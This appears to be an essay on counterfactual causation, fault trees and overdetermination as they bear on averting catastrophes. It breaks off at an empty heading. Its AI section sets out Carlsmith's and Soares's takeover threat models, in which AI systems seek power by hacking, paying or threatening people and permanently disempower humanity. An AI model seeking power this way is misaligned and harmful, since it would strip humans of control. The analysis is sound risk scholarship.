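# Whether one intervention can avert a future catastrophe when its causes are uncertain

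## What does it mean for one intervention to avert a catastrophe?

Nuclear wars, pandemics and large industrial accidents result from processes with many steps, as would a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence (AI). People who try to prevent one usually act on a single step. For example, a government closes a laboratory that handles a dangerous virus, an officer refuses to pass on an order to launch, or a company decides not to release an AI model that could help an attacker. Each hopes to prevent the catastrophe or at least make it less likely. Whether they succeed depends on the rest of the process, which they often know only in part.

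An intervention here is a deliberate change to one part of a causal process, made to prevent a harm or make it less likely. Philosophers and statisticians also use the word for any change, whether or not a person makes it, that affects an outcome only through the one factor it alters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* calls such a change "surgical". A change is not surgical if, for example, an experimenter gives patients a drug that does nothing and they recover faster because receiving a drug encourages them. Preventive measures are rarely surgical. Closing a laboratory removes the danger from the virus it holds, but news of the closure also affects other laboratories, independently of that virus.

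### Counterfactuals and dependence

To claim that an intervention averted a harm is to claim that the harm would have happened without the intervention. This is a counterfactual, a statement of what would happen, or would have happened, if something were different.

*Causation* (1973), by the philosopher David Lewis, contains the best-known account of how counterfactuals bear on causes. Lewis compares the actual world with other possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have gone. "If A were the case, C would be the case" is true when some world with both A and C is closer to the actual world than any world with A but not C. It is also trivially true when A is impossible. Closeness is overall similarity, both in particular facts and in the laws of nature.

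The procedure is to hold the past fixed, change one event, and ask what follows. Lewis holds the past fixed because the smallest departure from actual history usually leaves everything as it was until just before that event. If the laws of nature are deterministic, even that small change violates them somewhere. Lewis accepts the violation because the alternative is that the whole past would have been different.

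His example of a barometer shows why the rule matters for prevention. The reading depends on the air pressure, but if the reading had been higher, the barometer would have been wrong and the pressure would not have been higher. Forcing the needle up therefore changes a sign of the coming storm without preventing it.

One event counterfactually depends on another if it would not have occurred without the other. Lewis defines this relation using two counterfactuals. For a prevention, these are that the catastrophe would not happen with the intervention and that it would happen without it. Both must be true. If the catastrophe was never going to happen, the second is false, however well people carried out the intervention.

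Lewis's 1973 paper deals with events, and a catastrophe that does not happen is the absence of an event. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) notes that he later extended his account to absences, partly to cover cases such as a gardener whose failure to water the plants kills them. It also describes decades of doubt about whether any simple counterfactual analysis captures causation. Much of that dispute concerns cases where one event causes another but the second does not depend on the first, for instance because a backup cause would have produced it anyway. Someone who wants to prevent a harm can set most of this dispute aside, because she needs to know whether the harm depends on what she does.

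Whether an intervention averts a catastrophe depends on the circumstances as well as the act. In *Causation as Influence*, Lewis (2004) borrows a case from Michael McDermott in which an American president is about to launch a nuclear attack on Russia and an assistant stops him. Russia would have struck back, so an ordinary citizen, Joe Blow, would not have eaten breakfast the next day if the assistant had not acted. If Russia had no weapons, the assistant could do exactly the same thing, but Joe Blow would have eaten breakfast either way.

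### Necessary and sufficient causes

A cause is sufficient for a harm if the harm follows whenever the cause is present, and necessary if the harm cannot happen without it. Most causes that people try to remove are neither. *Causes and Conditions* (Mackie, 1965) illustrates this with a house fire that experts trace to an electrical short circuit. The short circuit was not necessary for a fire, since an overturned oil stove could have started one. It was not sufficient either, since the fire also needed flammable material nearby and would not have happened with a working sprinkler in the right place.

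On Mackie's account, the experts mean that the short circuit belonged to a set of conditions that together were sufficient for the fire, and that the others would not have produced it without the short circuit. He calls such a cause an inus condition, from the initials of "insufficient but necessary part" of a condition that is itself "unnecessary but sufficient". He writes the full cause of house fires as "ABC or DEF or GHI or ...". Here A might be the short circuit, B the flammable material and C the absence of a sprinkler, while DEF and GHI are other sufficient sets, one of which might include the stove.

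Each of these sets is a route to the harm, a set of steps that together are sufficient for it. Repairing the wiring removes A and closes the route ABC, as would clearing out the flammable material or installing a sprinkler, but these measures may leave DEF open. Mackie does allow for a condition that appears in every set and is therefore necessary for the harm. Such a condition is a shared step, because every route requires it.

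The short circuit can still have been necessary on the day. Mackie's experts find the short circuit and also establish that no other sufficient set of conditions was present in the house at the time. According to *Notes on Chapter 1 of Mackie's The Cement of the Universe*, he later held that the core of the ordinary idea of causation is that a cause is necessary in the circumstances, so that the effect would not have occurred in those circumstances without it. This is very close to Lewis's dependence. Such necessity is harder to establish before the event than after it. An investigator can walk through the house and check that the stove was upright, but someone acting in advance does not know which of the other sets will be complete on the day.

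### Four results that people call "averting"

The word "avert" covers several results, and people who agree that an intervention averted a catastrophe may have different ones in mind.

**The harm never happens.** This is the strictest sense, and it usually needs a time limit. The statisticians Dawid and Musio (2021) point out in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* that death is certain with or without a given exposure, so we can say only that a person would not have died that year without it. A claim to have averted a war or an epidemic likewise needs to specify a period.

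**The harm becomes less probable.** The Stanford entry on counterfactual theories describes Lewis's case of a bomb that goes off if a Geiger counter registers enough clicks within ten minutes, and adds a dial that sets how many clicks are enough. Someone who turns the dial to make an explosion less likely has not ruled it out. *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) draws the same distinction formally, noting that the standard definition of dependence assumes that changing the cause is certain to change the effect, and must be generalised where that certainty is missing.

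Lowering the probability of a catastrophe is a real result, but it may not change what happens. Lewis imagines two terrorists who each put an unreliable bomb on a different aircraft. One bomb explodes and the other does not, and a newspaper prints the headline "Airline bomb disaster". The bomb that failed had made such a headline more probable without causing it. So a guard who had found and removed that bomb would have made the headline less probable, but the newspaper would still have printed it.

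**The harm comes later.** In another of Lewis's examples, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but without her throw Billy's rock would have shattered it a moment later. Suzy's throw made the bottle break sooner. An intervention may instead delay a harm without preventing it, and how much the delay is worth is a separate question.

An intervention can prevent one particular catastrophe while another of the same kind happens instead. Lewis observes that if Socrates had fled Athens and a lion had eaten him, the death he actually died would not have occurred, but a different event would have been "the death of Socrates". Similarly, a vaccination campaign might stop one epidemic while a different virus causes another of the same size. It is then true that the campaign averted "the epidemic" if the phrase refers to the first one, but false if it means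 any epidemic at all.

There is no sharp line between the last two results and the first. Lewis thinks it is indeterminate how much later or how different a harm must be to count as another harm, because speakers have never settled the question. He once postponed a seminar talk from October to December and regarded it as the same talk, although the discussion must have gone quite differently. We can make claims about prevention without settling the question if we specify which harm we mean, by what date, and whether a substitute would count.

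### The question beforehand and the question afterwards

People ask about a change's effects both before and after making it. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) calls the first setting *ex ante* and the second *ex post*, and notes that forward-looking notions tend to help people who are still designing a system.

Dawid and Musio explain the difference through a lawsuit in which more than three thousand women sued Pfizer, claiming that its drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. Before taking the drug, an imagined plaintiff, Juanita, needs two forecasts, her risk of diabetes with it and her risk without it. Good data on people like her can in principle supply both. Three years later, she has taken the drug and has diabetes. She knows that both events happened, but not whether the drug caused her diabetes. To find out, she would have to see a world in which she never took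 it. The court drew a similar distinction. It was willing to consider whether the highest dose could cause diabetes in general, but the women in the individual cases before it could not establish that the drug had caused theirs.

Both the forward and the backward question can be asked about populations or individuals. *Causality without potential outcomes and the dynamic approach* (2019) gives the example of personalised medicine, where people ask the forward question about one patient. This matters here because a catastrophe may be a single case with no close precedent on record.

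The two answers can differ widely even when the figures are perfect. Suppose that an intervention lowers the chance of a disaster in the coming decade from 10% to 5%. That settles the question beforehand: the intervention takes five percentage points off the risk. The decade then passes quietly. Did the intervention avert a disaster? Dawid and Musio work out upper and lower limits for the probability that an exposure caused a harm, and the same arithmetic applies to a prevention:

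- In 100 such decades there would be 10 disasters without the intervention and 5 with it, which leaves 95 quiet decades.
- At least 5 of the quiet decades are quiet because of the intervention.
- At most 10 are. That would require the intervention to have prevented all 10 of the original disasters and to have caused 5 new ones.

So the probability that the intervention averted a disaster in this quiet decade is between 5/95 and 10/95, or about 5% to 11%, assuming that the decision to intervene was unrelated to how the decade would otherwise have gone. We cannot tell from more records of outcomes alone where in that range the probability lies, because nobody observes the same decade both with and without the intervention. Knowing how the intervention works can narrow the range. For example, if it cannot itself cause a disaster, the probability is the lower figure. An intervention that halves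 the risk has therefore probably made no difference to the outcome, but the question beforehand was still the right one for deciding whether to carry it out.

### Three things that may be uncertain

Suppose Mackie's house has not yet caught fire. The owner is about to pay an electrician to replace the old wiring, and a friend warns her that it might not work. The friend could mean any of the following.

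There may be an oil stove in a back room that nobody has mentioned, or some way for a fire to start that nobody has thought of. The house could then burn down even if the new wiring works perfectly. This is structural uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which routes to a catastrophe exist and how they connect. Somebody would have to search the house to reduce it, because better statistics on wiring would not reveal other ways for a fire to start.

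Or the two of them may know every hazard in the house but be unsure how often new wiring fails. The repair might cut the yearly chance of a fire from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, or only to 1 in 150. Here the statistics are what the owner needs, and "it might not work" means that the benefit may be small or that she may be unlucky and have a fire anyway.

The friend may also be thinking of the tenant, who never dared to run three heaters on the old wiring but will once it is repaired. Neither a search of the house nor the electrician's records would reveal this, because the repair itself will change the tenant's behaviour. The owner would do better to talk to the tenant. In other cases, the person who responds to the intervention is an opponent. The Stanford entry on counterfactual theories describes two assassins who aim at a dictator, the second of whom holds his fire only because he sees the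 first one shoot. If a bodyguard had disabled the first rifle, the second assassin would have fired.

Uncertainty about how people would respond to an intervention also affects judgments made after the harm has occurred. Dawid and Musio discuss the American states that sued tobacco companies for the extra cost to their health services, arguing that the companies should have published what they knew about smoking. Had the companies done so, many people would have given up smoking and lived longer, and the health services might have paid more for their care. The states' claim seems to require a different comparison, with a world in which people lived as long as they actually did but were healthier. Dawid and Musio think the right comparison depends on the purpose of the inquiry, and evidence about smoking cannot settle which one to use.

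Someone who hopes to prevent a catastrophe may face all three uncertainties at once, with no house to search and no record of earlier cases. When is changing one step enough to prevent it? If it may not be enough, how much is the change worth, and how should she choose between interventions when nobody will be able to check what any of them did?

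## When is blocking one step enough?

Engineers face this question when they decide which part of a rocket or nuclear plant to make safer, and since the 1960s they have used fault trees to answer it. A fault tree is a diagram of the combinations of smaller events that would produce one unwanted event, called the top event. In *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) advise analysts to work back from the top event in the smallest steps they can. For example, if no water comes out of a tap, either something is blocking the tap or no water is reaching it. An analyst who jumps to a burst water main may miss a closed valve between the main and the tap.

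They wrote the handbook for NASA, which had once avoided such methods. Early in the Apollo programme, the calculated chance of sending astronauts to the Moon and bringing them back safely was so low that it discouraged NASA from using numerical risk analysis until after the Challenger accident in 1986.

Two kinds of junction connect the events in a fault tree. At an AND-gate, the event above occurs only if all the events below it occur. For example, a spacecraft circuit might lose power only if two fuel cells and a battery all fail. At an OR-gate, any one of the events below is enough. A valve may be shut because the hardware has failed, somebody is testing it, or somebody closed it by mistake.

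Whether blocking one step is enough can depend on the harm, even with the same equipment. Suppose water flows from a tank to a room through two valves, one after the other. A flood requires the tank to release water and both valves to let it through, so closing either valve prevents it. But an empty tank or a single valve stuck shut can leave the room without water when it needs some, and repairing one part doesn't stop the other two from failing.

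### Routes and shared steps

A cut set is a set of basic events that will produce the top event if they all occur. It is minimal if removing any one event would leave the others insufficient. Each minimal cut set is therefore a route to the harm with no unnecessary steps. ABC and DEF in Mackie's account of house fires are minimal cut sets. Engineers still rely on minimal cut sets, and the Electric Power Research Institute's *CSA Tutorial* (2026) teaches how to use them to find a system's weak points.

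Given the full list of minimal cut sets, we can check whether blocking one event is certain to avert the harm. It is if the event is a shared step, meaning that it belongs to every set, because no set can be completed once that event is impossible. If even one set does not contain the event, that set may still be completed, and then the harm follows.

Blocking one step is enough to rule out a harm if that step belongs to every minimal cut set. A single chain has only one such set, so blocking any step works. With parallel routes, the step must be common to all of them. For example, if a harm requires X together with either Y or Z, the minimal cut sets are XY and XZ. Blocking X prevents the harm, but blocking only Y still allows it to occur through XZ. If the routes have no step in common, at least two events must be blocked.

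This result assumes that the list is complete, that the block works, and that blocking the event does not open a new route. The list is easy to get wrong, because a process that looks like a chain may have shortcuts. Convergence Analysis, a group that studies existential risks (threats of human extinction or a comparable permanent loss), diagrammed how a dangerous technology could lead to catastrophe. In the simplest version, researchers discover something dangerous, the information spreads, somebody uses it, people are harmed, and civilisation collapses and never recovers. Stopping the information from spreading would be enough if this were the only route. But military scientists might release a pathogen they had developed themselves, or it might escape from their laboratory by accident, and restrictions on publishing would prevent neither. Not every route passes through collapse either.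 Some disasters could kill everyone directly, and seed banks that help survivors restart farming would then be useless.

The diagrams also suggest where one measure might help against several catastrophes. An asteroid and an engineered pathogen need very different kinds of prevention, but their effects may be similar once the harm has begun. Refuges where people could survive might therefore help in both cases.

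### Two routes, with numbers

When the routes share no step, the value of blocking one depends on how they are related. Suppose Mackie's house could burn down this winter in only two ways. Route A is a short circuit in the old wiring, with a probability of 0.20. Route B is an overturned oil stove, with a probability of 0.30. These figures are far too high for a real house, but they keep the arithmetic simple. The owner can rewire the house, which blocks route A completely and leaves route B unchanged.

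The house survives only if neither route is complete. If the routes are independent, the probability of that is 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56, so the total risk is 0.44. Rewiring lowers the risk to 0.30, a reduction of 0.14. The reduction is less than the wiring route's 0.20 because both routes would be complete with probability 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06, and the stove would then burn the house down anyway.

In general, blocking route A reduces the risk by the probability that A is complete and B is not. If the tenant heats the house all winter with either electric heaters or the stove, never both, only one route can be complete, and rewiring reduces the risk by the full 0.20. If the wiring fails only in winters when the stove also starts a fire, rewiring does not reduce the risk.

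| How the routes are related | Risk with old wiring | Risk after rewiring | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| They exclude each other | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| They are independent | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| A is complete only when B is | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |

The owner could know both probabilities exactly and still not know whether rewiring lowers the risk by 20 percentage points or not at all. A common shortcut hides this uncertainty. Stamatelatos and colleagues note that fault-tree software often adds up the probabilities of the minimal cut sets. That works well when the probabilities are small, but they recommend a more accurate method if the sum is above 0.1. Here, the sum would be 0.50, and the shortcut would show rewiring lowering the risk by 0.20 in all three cases.

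### When the list of routes may be wrong

So far the owner knows that there is a stove. Now suppose that she has only heard a rumour about one, and has a credence of 0.4 that there is no stove and the wiring is the only route. Otherwise, the stove exists and the two routes are independent. We can calculate the risk by averaging over the two possibilities:

- With the old wiring, the risk is 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.6 × 0.44 = 0.344.
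- After rewiring, it is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.18.

Rewiring therefore reduces the risk by 0.164. An owner who had never heard the rumour would expect it to reduce the risk by 0.20, leaving none. She would slightly overestimate the benefit and badly underestimate the remaining danger. Her mistake might not affect whether she should rewire the house, but it would matter a great deal if she then cancelled her insurance.

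Her estimate of the benefit is close only because the routes are independent. Suppose instead that the wiring fails only in winters when any stove present would also start a fire. Rewiring then helps only if there is no stove, and the reduction falls to 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.08.

This method works only for routes that somebody has thought of. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), an earlier manual for American nuclear regulators, warns that "if our model is grossly in error, so also will be our decision". It calls a decision correct if the information available at the time supports it, and good if it turns out well. Rewiring the house could therefore be the correct decision even if a stove nobody knew about burned it down a week later.

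### Which step matters most?

Engineers compare the events in a fault tree using importance measures such as risk reduction worth, which is how much the risk would fall if a given event could not occur. If the routes are independent, it is 0.14 for the wiring and 0.44 − 0.20 = 0.24 for the stove. If both fixes cost the same and the owner can afford only one, she should remove the stove.

Birnbaum importance is the difference between the risk if an event is certain to occur and the risk if it cannot occur. The risk is 1 if the wiring is certain to cause a fire and 0.30 if it cannot, so the wiring's Birnbaum importance is 0.70. For the stove, it is 1 − 0.20 = 0.80. Birnbaum importance doesn't depend on how likely the event is now, but it is useful for judging interventions that only make an event less likely. If an electrician can only halve the chance of a short circuit, from 0.20 to 0.10,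 the total risk falls by 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.07.

The stove ranks first on both measures, but an event can have a high Birnbaum importance and a low risk reduction worth. A meteorite would certainly destroy the house, but protecting the house from meteorites would barely reduce the risk, because they hardly ever hit houses.

Stamatelatos and colleagues report that in many past analyses, fewer than 20% of the basic events contributed more than 90% of the top event's probability. This is encouraging for anyone who can carry out only one intervention, but those analyses covered engineered systems with known designs, and often with records of how frequently parts had failed. Nobody has comparable records for the steps to an unprecedented catastrophe. The measures also hold every other probability constant, so they don't account for a tenant who runs more heaters because he trusts the new wiring.

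### One cause behind several failures

A single cause may make several things fail at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Stamatelatos and colleagues illustrate this with a system that fails only if three identical parts all fail. Each part has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three parts fail is 1 in a billion. But if 1% of failures come from something that affects all three parts, such as a manufacturing flaw, the chance is about 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times higher. Layers of protection that look independent may therefore offer much less safety than they seem to.

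A common cause has a different effect when any one failure is enough for the harm. Suppose that a severe winter has a probability of 0.20, and that in such a winter the tenant overloads the wiring and also knocks over the stove while huddling round it, and either would burn the house down. The wiring never fails otherwise. The stove may also start a fire when he cooks on it, with a probability of 0.125 whatever the weather. The wiring still has a probability of 0.20 and the stove one of 0.30, but now A is complete only when B is, so the total risk is 0.30. The owner has three options:

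- Rewiring leaves the risk at 0.30.
- Removing the stove leaves 0.20.
- Installing central heating, so that the tenant has no reason to overload the wiring or huddle round the stove, leaves 0.125.

Central heating reduces the risk of fire the most because it acts on the cause the two routes share. It does not rule out a fire, because the tenant still cooks on the stove. A common cause can be the best place to intervene even when it is not a shared step.

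### The chain argument about AI

People who worry about a catastrophe from AI disagree about its structure as well as its probability. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, presents one version of the worry as a chain of six premises about the period up to 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could gain from power.
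2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build systems of this kind that do not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some of the deployed systems will seek power in ways that do enormous damage, of the order of a trillion dollars.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers almost all of humanity.
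6. This will be an existential catastrophe.

Each premise is conditional on the earlier ones. Carlsmith put the probability of the whole chain at about 5%, and a year later he raised it to more than 10%.

All six premises have to hold for this particular catastrophe to happen, so a single intervention could prevent it by making one of them false. For example, research might make safe systems easier to build (premise 3), or governments might contain the first systems that misbehave (premise 5). No intervention can target premise 6, because it is a judgement about how bad the outcome would be. Carlsmith thinks an adequate response will probably have to address at least one of three underlying factors: the difficulty of making such systems safe, the strong incentives to deploy them anyway, and the number of actors in a position to take the risk.

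Some steps can happen in more than one way. An AI system might gain power by breaking into computers, making money, paying or threatening people to work for it, or influencing politics. Better computer security would block only the first of these. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes a similar point about whether AI that can do science and engineering would quickly outperform humans. It argues that such systems could have many advantages over people, including speed and mathematical ability, and that any of several would be enough on its own. If so, removing one advantage would not block the step. An argument may therefore need all six of its premises to be true, while each measure available to governments and companies blocks only one of the ways a premise could come true.

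Carlsmith also says that his is not the only version of the worry. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists other ways a catastrophe could begin, including human misuse, failures within organisations, and competition between developers. In cases of misuse, the AI system may be doing exactly what its user wants, so even a complete solution to the problem in premise 3 would not prevent them. The paper concludes that blocking an essential step can lower the risk of one pathway, but that a claim about overall risk also requires examining the others.

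### Does multiplying the stages understate the risk?

A product of six probabilities is very sensitive to each of them. If Carlsmith's premises were all equally likely, each would need a probability of about 61% to give a total of 5%. At 68% each, the total would be about 10%. Slightly underestimating each one can therefore halve the final estimate.

Critics say arguments like this can commit the "multiple-stage fallacy", one form of which is treating stages as independent when they tend to occur together. If a fire required both the short circuit (probability 0.20) and the overturned stove (0.30), multiplying the two would give 0.06. But if the wiring fails only when the stove also falls over, the correct figure is 0.20. Carlsmith guards against this error by making each premise conditional on the earlier ones, so that multiplying the probabilities is correct. Even so, someone who finds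 premise 4 unlikely may struggle to judge premise 5 as if premise 4 had already come true.

The product may also understate the total risk because it covers only one route to catastrophe. If Carlsmith's probabilities were all right, the total risk from AI would be at least as high as his figure and might be much higher.

If the stages in Carlsmith's chain are more likely to occur together than he thinks, the chain is more dangerous and breaking it is worth more. If he has left out other routes to catastrophe, the total risk is higher, but breaking his chain is worth no more. It may be worth less, because some of the catastrophes it would have prevented might happen by another route.

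### The case for many routes

Nate Soares of MIRI, posting as So8res (2022), reverses Carlsmith's kind of picture in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*. He thinks disaster is the default and survival requires many things to go right. At least one leading developer must have enough time to make its AI safe. Researchers must notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it. The organisation must be able to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, and must not leak its technology to less careful groups. He puts the probability of ruin in our lifetimes above 90%, even without counting deliberate misuse.

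In a fault tree for this argument, the failures meet at an OR-gate, so any one of them can cause the catastrophe by itself. When there are many such routes, blocking one reduces the total risk only slightly. With ten independent routes, each with a probability of 0.20, the total risk is about 0.89, and blocking one route lowers it to about 0.87. That is a reduction of less than 0.03, compared with 0.14 when the blocked route had the same probability but was one of only two.

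The intervention still raises the chance of survival by a quarter in both cases, from 0.56 to 0.70 with two routes and from about 0.107 to 0.134 with ten. The gain is small in the second case because there was little chance of survival to begin with. The gain grows if other people block other routes. In the house, rewiring alone raises the chance of survival by 0.14 and removing the stove alone raises it by 0.24, but doing both raises it by 0.44, more than the sum of the two. If Soares is right, an intervention is worth much more as part of a larger effort than by itself.

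So8res accepts that the failures on his list are not independent. Success on some items can make up for failure on others. For example, a good enough technical solution might make coordination between developers unnecessary. The items also all depend on how competent people and institutions are in general, so a world that can solve one of these problems is more likely to be able to solve the rest. Multiplying the separate chances of success would therefore understate the chance of survival. He says his argument would fail if humanity rapidly became much more competent about AI than it seems to be about everything else. An intervention that brought this about would act on many routes at once, like the central heating.

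He doubts that this will happen, and cites the American government's early response to Covid-19, when it banned private testing and confiscated protective equipment that states had bought. Carlsmith points to better responses elsewhere: nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to cut back on nuclear power, fewer states have nuclear weapons than he would have predicted in 1950, and scientists have refrained from cloning humans. None of these cases is similar enough to AI to settle the matter, but together they make it hard to assume that the response will always be incompetent.

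A commenter on the post, titotal, raises the different objection that any of the failures would end in ruin only if an AI system that had escaped human control also defeated humanity, a premise the post does not state. Rob Bensinger, who helped Soares edit the post, replies that human intelligence is a low bar. He notes that in Go, only a year passed between the first time a program beat a professional and the last time a professional beat the best program. But a board game is weak evidence about a conflict in the physical world, where an AI system would need resources and people could act against it.

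The objection shows that even the many-route argument contains shared steps. Each failure leads to ruin only if somebody builds a sufficiently powerful AI system and that system then defeats humanity. These shared steps correspond to X in XY and XZ, and the separate failures correspond to Y and Z. Making it impossible to build such a system would close every route at once, however likely each was. But many organisations might be able to build one, so blocking this step could take many separate acts.

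Blocking one route to a catastrophe can also make another more likely. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen? (2026)* contrasts measures that restrict access to AI with measures that spread it more widely. Allowing only governments and trusted parties to use the most capable models might prevent some disasters, but it could also concentrate power in a few hands. In the house example, rewiring left a risk of 0.30 from route B. If rewiring also made the tenant careless with the stove and raised that risk to 0.44, the house would be no safer than before, and any larger increase would make it more dangerous.

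### Risks that build up

All of these arguments treat a catastrophe as the result of identifiable failures. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes between decisive and accumulative AI risks. A decisive risk is one of an abrupt, large-scale catastrophe. Accumulative risks weaken many connected systems over time, until a trigger they could once have withstood makes them collapse. Kate Vredenburgh applies this distinction in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*.

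Her example is a financial crisis. For decades, banks held less and less cash in reserve. Any bank that ran short could borrow from the others, so nothing seemed wrong and no failure prompted stricter rules. Once reserves were low enough, a shock that used to be harmless could bring down the whole system. In the same way, governments, armies and companies might come to depend on connected AI systems without any one decision being disastrous.

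A fault tree can represent part of this with a gate that requires a certain number of failures. Suppose a collapse occurs if any two of three systems fail, and each fails independently with probability 0.20. The minimal cut sets are the three possible pairs, and no system belongs to all of them, so no single system is a shared step. The risk is 0.104, and making one system completely safe reduces it to 0.04. With hundreds of systems and a high threshold, securing one would hardly matter. An ordinary fault tree shows a system at a single time, so it does not capture how reserves run down.

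Vredenburgh uses the distinction to criticize a model by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in which any one of four things is enough for humanity to survive. Technical limits might keep AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy us, or society might ban it. If neither happens, its goals might be compatible with our survival, or safety measures might work perfectly. She replies that technical limits would not protect us from an accumulative risk, because widespread use of less powerful AI could still make institutions fragile. She also doubts that an accident would prompt a ban in time. Before the tipping point, the system absorbs its failures, so there may be no accident serious enough to change public opinion.

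In such cases, blocking one trigger may not be enough, because another could do the same damage. The routes all involve a fragile system, and making it less fragile takes continuing work. Vredenburgh recommends monitoring and testing the resilience of the whole system, as central banks do when they calculate whether banks could withstand a sudden shock. These tests don't prevent a crisis by themselves, but regulators can use them to decide when to demand larger reserves. She adds that methods for measuring how vulnerable societies are to AI still need to be developed.

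Sienicki and Sienicki describe a similar process in which people gradually hand over decisions to AI systems until they can no longer take them back. They stress that delegation alone is not a catastrophe, because people may keep the right to overrule the systems and the ability to replace them. An intervention could therefore preserve that right and that ability without opposing each new use of AI.

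According to Vredenburgh, each decision to deploy another AI system may add very little risk and bring real benefits, so that even a cautious regulator who judges the decisions one at a time would approve each of them. The same regulator might reject them all if she considered them together. Because refusing any one system would make almost no difference to this kind of risk, she may need a rule that covers the whole series to reduce it.

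## What if another cause would have produced the same harm?

Suppose the owner of Mackie's house has not yet called the electrician when, one winter night, the wiring shorts, the stove falls over, and the house burns down. Either one alone would have burned it down. So if a cause is something without which the harm would not have happened, neither the short circuit nor the stove caused the fire.

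Under what lawyers call the but-for test, an act causes a harm only if the harm would not have happened but for the act. The test implies, strangely, that neither hazard caused the loss of the house, but it correctly implies that fixing only one hazard would not have saved it. Philosophers have proposed many improvements to the test, but only some help someone trying to prevent a harm.

### Overdetermination and preemption

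The burned house is a case of overdetermination, in which two or more causes operate and each alone would have been enough to produce the effect. In preemption, one cause produces the effect and so stops a backup cause that would otherwise have produced it.

Two assassins, A and B, take aim at a dictator. If both fire and their bullets arrive at the same instant, the death has two sufficient causes. If B holds his fire because he sees A pull her trigger, A's shot preempts his. In both cases the dictator would have died without A's shot, so the shot fails the but-for test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis thought that simultaneous shots were a poor test of a theory of causation because people have no clear judgement about them. But when B never fires, A clearly killed the dictator.

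Lewis's solution in 1973 was to look for a chain of events in which each event depends on the one before. A's bullet would not have been in the air if she had not fired. The death depends on the bullet because B has already decided not to shoot by the time it is in the air, and Lewis holds that past decision fixed when we imagine the bullet gone. A's shot therefore caused the death, and no such chain leads from B's taking aim to the death.

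The chain also shows where a bodyguard could have intervened. Disabling A's rifle beforehand would only lead B to fire. But by the time A's bullet is in the air, B has already stood down, so the bodyguard can save the dictator by stopping the bullet with a screen, as long as other guards seize both assassins before they can shoot again.

Suppose that B also fires, and that his bullet is a moment behind A's. This is late preemption, as when Suzy and Billy throw rocks at the bottle. If A's bullet vanished at any point in its flight, B's would kill the dictator instead. The death therefore doesn't depend on anything that happens between A's shot and the death. This breaks the chain of dependence that Lewis's 1973 theory requires, so the theory cannot count A's shot as a cause.

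| What B does | Guard disables A's rifle beforehand | Guard stops only A's bullet in flight |
|---|---|---|
| Fires only if A does not | Dictator dies | Dictator lives |
| Fires too, with a later bullet | Dictator dies | Dictator dies |
| Fires too, and the bullets arrive together | Dictator dies | Dictator dies |

Lewis considered several repairs, including treating a death one moment later as a different death, so that the actual death would depend on A's shot. He rejected this one because it would count too many things as causes. If a poison works more slowly on a full stomach, the victim's dinner changes the time of his death, but we would not say that the dinner killed him.

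He later suggested comparing the actual process with an identical one in a world where B is absent. In that world the death depends on A's shot, so the shot should count as a cause in the actual world too. In 2000 he tried a third idea, that a cause influences whether, when and how its effect happens. Small changes to Suzy's throw, but not to Billy's, would change how the bottle shatters. But if rain in December delays a forest fire from January to February, this idea counts the rain as a cause of the fire, which most people would deny.

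These repairs all let us say that A killed the dictator in the late case, but the bodyguard still could not save him by stopping A alone.

Tracing causation through chains can also count too many things as causes. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks, and walks on. The boulder caused the ducking, and the ducking allowed the hiker to keep walking, so by Lewis's reasoning the boulder caused the hiker to keep walking. Lewis accepted this conclusion, but many philosophers reject it because the hiker would have kept walking if there had been no boulder.

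### When a second safeguard stands behind the first

Safeguards, like assassins, can be redundant. In *Preemptive Prevention* (2000), the philosopher John Collins discusses somebody who catches a ball on its way to a window. If a solid wall stands between the catcher and the window, we are inclined to say the catch prevented no damage. If a second catcher stands there instead, we are more inclined to give the first one credit, even if the second would certainly have caught the ball. The but-for test cannot explain the difference, because in both cases the window would have been safe without the first catch.

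Hitchcock (2007), in *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason*, suggests that whether the first catch prevented the damage depends on whether we take the backup's possible failure seriously. We treat the wall as a fixed part of the scene, so the window was never under threat, but we think the second catcher might have missed, so the first catch counts as prevention.

This also matters before the ball is thrown, because a safeguard that has a backup reduces risk only if the backup might fail. Suppose the first catcher drops one ball in ten and the second drops one in five, independently of each other. With only the second catcher in place, the risk to the window is 0.20. Adding the first lowers it to 0.02. If a wall stands in front of the window, the risk is already zero, and adding the first catcher doesn't change it.

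Hitchcock also asks whether preventing a harm is a kind of causing. In his main example, an assassin poisons a man's coffee, a bodyguard adds an antidote, and the man survives. His survival depends on the antidote only because there was poison in the cup. Hitchcock calls this parasitic dependence and leaves open whether it is real causation. We have to mention the poison to explain how the antidote saved the man, though we could explain a death from poison without mentioning any antidote.

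When a bodyguard and his assistant each add enough antidote to a man's poisoned coffee, either dose alone would save him. Hitchcock notes that his theory at first implies that neither of them saved the man. In a more detailed model, which records the state of the coffee after each dose, whoever added the antidote first saved him, even though he would have lived without that person's dose.

### Stopping someone who would have stopped the harm

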